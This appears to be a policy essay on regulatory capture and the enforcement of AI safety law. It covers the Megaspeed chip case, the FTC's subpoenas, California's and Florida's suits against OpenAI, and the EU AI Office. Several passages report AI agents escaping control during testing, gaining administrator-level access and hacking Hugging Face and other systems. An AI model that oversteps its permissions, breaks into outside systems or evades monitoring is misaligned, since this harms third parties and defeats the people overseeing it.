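**Dependence on information.** Developers know far more about their models than any government does. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used "information capture" to describe companies overwhelming a regulator with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in public comments on AI policy. The researchers collected 2,664 comments of two pages or more on 40 proposals and requests for information issued by ten federal agencies, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

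The results were nearly the opposite of what Wagner's account suggests. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own work, but businesses weren't unusual in this. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

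A count of citations doesn't measure influence, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out much of the information that regulators depend on companies for. A developer's unpublished test results might have no citation attached, and the developer can discuss them at a meeting instead of putting them in a public comment. Tran and colleagues also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they read it.

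**Shared outlook.** Officials can come to share an industry's view of a problem without expecting a reward. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, and his senior AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were both venture capitalists. But Trump presumably knew their views when he chose them, so those views may be better evidence of political control than of capture.

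Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of lawyers, schools, health care providers and media companies, who could use a central regulator to protect themselves from it. Capture by these groups would probably produce stricter rules, though not necessarily ones that prevent catastrophes.

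### What would prove capture

Accusing a regulator of capture is easier than proving it. Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser must say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. An agency that agrees with a company may have been persuaded by a good argument. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them.

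Research on AI companies mostly concerns the last part of this test. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage around large AI events and found 27 known patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show which methods companies use, but rarely that those methods changed a particular decision.

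### Megaspeed

The Commerce Department's treatment of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, is a useful test case because much of the sequence of events is now public.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Agents visit Megaspeed with Singaporean police, and Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list |
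| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emails the investigators |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over |
| November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology |

Teter emailed the investigators to ask for a meeting, and wrote that Jeff Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had given him permission to contact them. They declined. Some of them feared the contact could compromise the case, partly because they hadn't ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang*, which summarises the New York Times report. The investigators forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them within hours to follow the regulations. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and transfer the case. Officials told the New York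 Times that the handover was unusual and may have delayed efforts to stop shipments.

Commerce replies that Kessler never ordered anyone to share information or meet Nvidia. Nvidia says it contacts officials to provide information and ask for guidance. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says inspections found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. In a joint statement on 16 November, Commerce and Justice described an inquiry that grew into a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and didn't mention the Entity List.

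By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the transfer is weak evidence of capture. Nvidia emailed the investigators, but no public evidence shows that the email caused the transfer. A criminal investigation also threatens a suspected smuggler more than an administrative one does.

The delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List is harder to explain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company listed for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a column on a conservative site. Bessent had reason to blame another department. Still, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed reportedly received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia's own ban (Tom's Hardware, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Nvidia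 says it had Commerce's permission to ship to Megaspeed. Prosecutors sometimes ask an agency to hold back to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents visited in June 2025.

House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. Such influence would fit the material-reward channel, but it is unproven. Commerce may instead have been following the president. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. An agency that knew about this policy might have been lenient with a large Nvidia customer without hearing from Nvidia. In that case, the company's influence would have worked through the White House,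 and rules on contact between companies and investigators would not have stopped it.

Commerce listed Megaspeed two weeks after the New York Times report. This probably fits what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, though the report came more than two years, or nearly that long, after the department first became suspicious.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI labs

In July 2026, the FTC sided with the industry by proposing a policy statement against some state AI laws. Three months later, it subpoenaed two of the leading developers, which an agency under the industry's control would be unlikely to do.

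The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had started the inquiry before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face hack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The agency issued the subpoenas about two weeks after the confirmation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, citing Axios, reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and demanded records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

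The FTC can act against AI developers without an AI law. It could sue a developer that advertised stronger safeguards than it had, and it has already acted against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks. A case on that basis could cover conduct that California's reporting duty missed.

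The FTC is still not independent of the president. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Trump resists slowing AI down, but a president can want fast development and also want to look tough on companies whose models break into other people's computers. In an AP-NORC poll cited by CBS News, eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A federal inquiry also helps the administration argue that states can leave the matter to Washington.

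The inquiry could also serve to punish companies the administration dislikes. Dickinson cites biased enforcement as one reason not to write special laws for new technologies, although the FTC is using a general law here. Anthropic is an obvious target, given what happened to Burns at CAISI, and the inquiry reportedly also covers METR, the nonprofit that analysed the Hugging Face hack. But this motive doesn't easily explain why OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena. Its president was a major donor to Leading the Future, which, like the administration, wants to override state AI laws.

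A subpoena requires little of the agency and does not commit it to further action. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). A settlement would be much better evidence that the agency was willing to act against the industry. FTC orders typically last 20 years, and in data-security cases they often require regular assessments by an outside expert. A similar order against OpenAI could require something close to the audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

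## Why elected attorneys general take AI cases

State attorneys general can sue AI companies under consumer-protection laws much like the one the FTC enforces, and voters elect them in 43 states. They defend the state in court, bring civil cases on the public's behalf, and have wide freedom to decide which companies to sue. The job often leads to higher office. In California, Jerry Brown went from attorney general to governor, Kamala Harris to US senator, and Xavier Becerra to US health secretary.

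An attorney general can sue an AI company without an AI-specific law, because every state bans deceptive business practices in some form. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* reminded developers that legislators made the law's language broad on purpose. Florida's law requires that a suit serve the public interest, but the Florida Attorney General's Office itself decides whether it does.

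### Ambition, party and coalitions

Elections can make an official focus more on a single subject. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued that when a governor appoints a regulator, voters can't judge the regulator's work separately from everything else the governor does. They found lower household electricity prices in states that elected their utility regulators. By the same reasoning, an elected attorney general should care more than a governor does about a popular but secondary issue like AI safety. The effect is probably weaker than for electricity, because voters also judge attorneys general on crime, immigration and fights with the president.

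Elections may also encourage public confrontation. *The Effect of the Election of Prosecutors on Criminal Trials* (2014), by Siddhartha Bandyopadhyay and Bryan McCannon, found that North Carolina's district attorneys relied more on jury trials when they were up for re-election. Those were local criminal cases, so the result is only suggestive for civil suits against technology companies.

In *Federalism on Trial* (2015), the political scientist Paul Nolette argued that joint lawsuits have made state attorneys general national policymakers, because a settlement can impose rules on an industry that Congress never passed. The best-known example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which 46 states obtained limits on cigarette advertising and about $206 billion over 25 years. A small office can join such a case cheaply and share the credit. In *Change and Continuity in the Role of State Attorneys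 General in the Obama and Trump Administrations* (2018), Nolette and Colin Provost found that lawsuits against the federal government had become sharply partisan, but attorneys general from both parties still cooperated in cases against companies.

Companies also court attorneys general. Eric Lipton's *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General* (2014), a New York Times investigation, described corporate lawyers and lobbyists who used donations and meetings at resorts to get investigations dropped or softened. An attorney general can therefore have electoral reasons to leave a company alone.

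### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had an early chance to enforce SB 53, five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires the company to follow its own framework.

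OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, although it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI didn't find the wording ambiguous.

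Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such a response is standard practice, and the office may have looked into the matter privately. Bonta had announced plans in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block, 2025, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*), so he may still have been short of people who could assess the watchdog's claim.

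### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack

Bonta already knew OpenAI well. In 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general reviewed its restructuring plan and used the review to press it on child safety, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. That September he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with its chief executive, Sam Altman (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). He then cleared the restructuring under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, dates his formal investigation to early September 2026. The hack, carried out by OpenAI's models less than a year after the agreement, gave him a reason to show that he would enforce his conditions.

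Reports disagree about when Attorney General Bonta first subpoenaed OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives October, while the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* gives September. September is almost certainly right, because the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena was served "yesterday". The office posted that release late on 30 September and revised it the next morning, so "yesterday" means 29 or 30 September.

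Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco, bringing two claims. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards during testing and missing or ignoring signs that agents were escaping. Bonta also alleges in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that its agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has not confirmed that these were 80 separate cyberattacks.

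Public nuisance is an old legal claim that covers conduct harming a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the value of testing that way. OpenAI can reply that it broke into a limited number of systems, and that hacking tests are how developers learn whether a model is dangerous.

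In California, public nuisance law has worked, though slowly, against a product that no specific statute covered. Local governments sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

Neither of the complaint's two claims is brought under SB 53. Its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a practice that breaks another law is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation about internal policies would fit that argument, at least if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. But press accounts of the suit don't describe such an argument.

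Bonta wants a court order, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order would make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would be

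80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But if it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, 100,000 customers would make the maximum $250 million per defendant. California courts have counted this way before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh, based on roughly 240,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each. The older consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53, even though its penalty for a single violation is 400 times smaller.

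Much of the dispute is about what information OpenAI gave the state. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

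### Why only one of the two became a lawsuit

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrong | Releasing a model without promised safeguards | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about it |
| Known harm | None | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| Main evidence | Disputed wording in OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's admissions, the victim's records and outside analysis |
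| Public attention | Mostly people who follow AI | National news for months |
| Timing | Nine months before the state election | Lawsuit 13 days after it |
| Public action | A statement | An investigation, subpoenas and a lawsuit |

Severity, evidence and public attention all favoured the second case, so a comparison of the two can't show which of them mattered most. Suppose that winning a case is worth 10 to an attorney general, losing it costs 10 and preparing it costs 2. If p is the chance of winning, the expected gain from suing is

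10p − 10(1 − p) − 2.

With even odds this is −2, so he doesn't sue. Better evidence that raised p to 70% would make it 2, and he would. Public attention that doubled the value of winning would make it 3, even if the evidence hadn't improved at all. An outsider would see the same lawsuit either way. (If attention also doubled the cost of losing, he would still stay out at even odds.)

The lack of a suitable law can't explain the office's public silence in February, because the Midas Project's allegation fitted SB 53 better than the Hugging Face hack did. The office could also have used the Unfair Competition Law against any misleading statement about safeguards. The nuisance claim would have been much weaker then, because the model hadn't harmed anyone.

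Bonta had said he would run for re-election as attorney general instead of for governor, and a suit filed 13 days after the vote came too late to help him with voters. He may still have gained from the investigation and the subpoena, which he announced in the two months before the election. He might also want another office later.

Bonta wanted the public to know about the case and promoted it in his newsletter the following Sunday, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. But an attorney general who cared only about safety would also have publicised it, partly to find witnesses. In late September, Bonta told TheWrap that AI was "a top priority" for his office and agreed that any action he took could fuel legislation. So he may have had a policy motive for seeking attention as well as a political one.

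Comparing how Bonta treated different companies in the same months is more informative. Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside systems, and he told TheWrap that he was looking "very closely" at Anthropic, but in November he sued only OpenAI. His election, his staff and the law were the same for all three companies. OpenAI's case differed in the scale of the attack, the publicity and the quarrel over documents, and any of these could explain why he started there. A later lawsuit over a serious incident that never made the news would be good evidence that he doesn't need publicity to act.

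### California's financial stake

California had a lot to lose by antagonising AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times, an August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion of the industry's venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper describes this both as about 90% of all US venture capital and as three times more than every other state combined. Those figures don't match, since 90% would be nine times the rest, but the state clearly depends on the industry by either measure. The money helped turn a projected budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

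Companies had already used this dependence against regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don't flee* (2025) reports that companies threatened to leave the state while lobbying against AI bills in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill, which Bonta had supported, that would have restricted children's use of companion chatbots. Newsom said he feared it would keep minors from using AI at all, while activists attributed the veto to the companies' threats.

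Bonta's suit shows that the state's financial interest doesn't always prevent enforcement. He and Newsom may differ partly because of their jobs. A governor has to balance the budget and gets blamed when employers leave, whereas an attorney general gets little credit for a surplus. California also has more power over OpenAI because the company is based there. A local court can order OpenAI to change how it builds and tests its models, and the company couldn't end a case about its past conduct by moving away.

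The money may still have influenced how strong a remedy Bonta sought. He wants safer testing, and his complaint praises the industry's benefits. Florida has much less to lose, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, and the two men also differ in party and temperament.

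### Other states

Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman on 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the hack. In the letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), they told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. They suggested that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but didn't allege a specific breach.

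The request to stop testing had no legal force, and complying could have made the public less safe. Hacking tests are one of the main ways to find out how dangerous a model is before its release, so a developer that stopped them but kept training would know less about the dangers of its model.

All 15 signatories of the OpenAI letter were Republicans, even though Donald Trump resists state regulation of AI. At least four of them (Ken Paxton of Texas, Steve Marshall of Alabama, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma) had entered 2026 races for governor or the US Senate. This fits the theory that ambition makes attorneys general more active, but the other 11 signed too, and signing a letter takes almost no effort. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, shows that even a signatory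 who had not led the effort could easily get publicity from the letter by announcing that he was holding OpenAI to account.

Much larger coalitions of attorneys general have acted on chatbots. In August 2025, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 companies about chatbots' sexually inappropriate conversations with children (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). In June 2026, a coalition of 42 subpoenaed OpenAI about its treatment of users, including children and the elderly (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

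Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI that month. Its ten-count suit named Altman personally and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). By mid-November at least eight states were suing over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children, given dangerous medical advice or coached people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

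Chatbot cases suit an elected attorney general because they involve identifiable victims, often in the attorney general's own state, and hardly anyone defends a product that encourages a teenager to commit suicide. A containment failure in a San Francisco laboratory is harder to explain to voters in Nebraska. States had also been preparing the chatbot cases for longer, which may explain some of the difference in numbers.

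### Visible harms and single defendants

Elected attorneys general tend to sue over harms that people can already see. If an AI model escaped but stayed inside its developer's network, the incident might reveal a worse danger than the Hugging Face hack and still not lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI also complains that the suit "appears to single out" one company for an industry-wide problem.

Some private groups tried to avoid that problem. Four days before Bonta filed his case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. But unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties.

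Suing one company may also discourage others from being candid. The most striking number in Bonta's complaint, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI. A competitor with as many could conclude that it is safer not to count them, or at least not to tell anyone. Bonta would presumably answer that he is also suing because OpenAI withheld information. A company that expects trouble for disclosing either too much or too little will want clear rules about what it has to report, but SB 53 doesn't yet provide them for most escapes.

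Still, a case that starts with a visible harm can uncover others. The investigation had produced the figure of 80 before the suit began. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the court could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. An order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors, though their lawyers would read it.

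Myrow cautioned that the public may learn much less if the case settles before trial. How much it learns would depend on what the attorney general demands in the settlement. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in May 1998, it required them to open millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers still use. Hubert Humphrey III, the attorney general who won those terms, was then running for governor and lost the election.

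## Enforcement when governments compete for investment

OpenAI can choose where to build its next office or data centre, even though it can't escape California's lawsuit by moving. A government competing with other countries for that investment may enforce its safety rules less strictly than it otherwise would.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries have the same AI safety law and each decides whether to enforce it. Enforcement in either country makes AI safer everywhere, which is worth 3 to each country. If only one enforces the law, companies move investment worth 4 from that country to the other. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

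| | B enforces | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A holds back** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B enforces the law, A gets 7 by holding back and 6 by enforcing. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by enforcing. Holding back is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both hold back and get 0, although each would get 6 if both enforced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

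More generally, let b be the value to a country of its own enforcement and m the investment that moves from the stricter country to the laxer one. Whatever the other country does, enforcing the law makes a country better off only when

b > m.

In the example, b is 3 and m is 4. If companies moved only half as much investment, m would be 2 and both countries would enforce the law without any treaty.

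Companies may well move less than they threaten to. A frontier developer depends on specialists who might not want to relocate, and data centres need land and cheap electricity more than a friendly regulator. The political scientist David Konisky found in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) that American states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws to what competing states did. In a race to the bottom, states would respond only when their competitors became laxer, but these states also responded when their competitors became stricter.

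Weak enforcement is a less visible way for governments to compete for investment than a weak law. A legislature has to repeal a law in public, whereas an agency can open fewer cases. But investors may not notice the leniency either, and they can't be sure it will last.

### Large markets

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the EU often sets standards for the whole world just by regulating its own market. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules, and it follows them everywhere if running two versions of its business would cost more. Bradford thinks this works only if the market is large, the regulator is strict and capable, the rules apply to something that can't easily move (such as consumers), and the company can't cheaply separate its EU business from the rest.

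The AI Act's safety duties meet most of these conditions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that they apply to every advanced model on the European market, whether its provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco (ECO, *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno*, 2026). A developer that moved from Paris to Texas would still have the same duties for any model it sold in Europe. Europe therefore has little investment to lose from such moves, so m is small.

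A developer can still stay out of Europe, but one that made a profit of $2 billion a year from European customers would leave only if compliance cost more than that. Delay is a cheaper threat to carry out, since launching every product three months late would cost the developer at most $500 million. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. European governments probably have more reason to fear getting products late than losing them altogether.

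### Who decides in Brussels

The AI Office investigates providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission, which has one member from each EU country, can fine them. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to regulate more strictly. They worried that doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow. Virkkunen's job of enforcing the AI Act can also conflict with her job of supporting European technology companies. In the Dublin speech where she described enforcement of the Act, she promised these companies public investment beyond a planned €5 billion fund. She said that safety and innovation reinforce each other. They may do so in the long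 run, but a dispute over a particular model could still force her to choose between them.

AI Office staff must enforce an untested law, and they depend on developers for access to models. The US government can also limit that access. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

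National governments want data centres and AI companies in their own countries. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral.

Members of the European Parliament, by contrast, mostly push for stronger enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants more staff and political support for the AI Office. Even Axel Voss, a German ally of von der Leyen, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

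### The Commission's record with governments

Political scientists use "forbearance" to mean a deliberate choice not to enforce a rule. In *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023), Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone studied the European Commission's forbearance towards governments that break EU law. The Commission can open a case against such a government and eventually take it to the EU's Court of Justice. Between 2004 and 2018, the number of cases it opened fell by 67% and referrals to the court fell by 87%, even though the EU had gained members.

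Kelemen and Pavone conclude from interviews with officials and other evidence that the Commission's leaders replaced many formal cases with private dialogue because they feared losing governments' support for new legislation. They doubt that governments had simply become more law-abiding.

This finding applies directly to the AI Act's requirement that governments name the national authorities that would enforce it. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and many governments missed it. A year later, the European Commission was still reminding them, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that enforcement depended on properly designated and funded authorities. The Commission could take late governments to court, but it needs their votes in the Council to pass EU laws.

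It's less clear that the finding applies to companies. OpenAI has no vote in the Council, and the Commission has fined technology companies billions of euros since 2017. A company might still benefit from forbearance if a powerful government takes its side. If so, the Commission would probably be more lenient towards companies that the US or French government is prepared to defend than towards a small provider that neither government cares about.

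The AI Office has begun with dialogue. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July a Commission official promised providers a "constructive dialogue". Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Regulators often start this way because it takes few resources and many companies comply when asked. It would be forbearance only if the Office went no further when a company didn't comply.

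### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's biggest concession so far came through legislation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI, which became law in July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

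Two months before the proposal, Virkkunen had opposed a delay but insisted that technical standards had to be ready, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They weren't, and the Commission gave this as the main reason for waiting. More than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

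The New York Times investigation found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, so competition probably contributed to the delay. But the companies that signed the July letter were European, and they would have wanted relief even if the United States had made no threats. The Omnibus also kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models. If American pressure had determined what the EU postponed, it would probably have postponed the duties that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic.

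### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office started enforcement with a small staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the Parliament in June that the office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported 38 additional staff at the end of July, but AFP put the total at about 125 in October. The sources may count temporary staff or unfilled posts differently. If the safety unit's 40 people divided their time equally among the ten or so most advanced providers, about four people would cover each provider.

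The office's first formal step was to send requests for information, which can lead to an investigation. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests that week. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about them the following weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported.

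Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The safety questions covered protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring how people use models after release.

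If a company ignores such a request, Euractiv explains, the Commission would first send a second one. It can also evaluate a model itself or order changes before it resorts to a fine. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely on providers' claims.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer break-ins before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters. This was a better result than California got from its narrower reporting duty. But OpenAI didn't report an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has acknowledged the missing report and that the AI Act required one. The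 Commission couldn't yet impose fines at the time.

In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins themselves. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is mild evidence against forbearance, because the office escalated when dialogue failed to produce what it wanted.

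According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), from the French site KultureGeek, says that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November.

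On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". By that estimate, proceedings in January would still come in time. They might not lead to a fine, and a company could spend years challenging one in the EU's courts.

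### Whether the Act covers models under test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing them. A developer can rely on the exemption, and the Commission can rely on Article 55.

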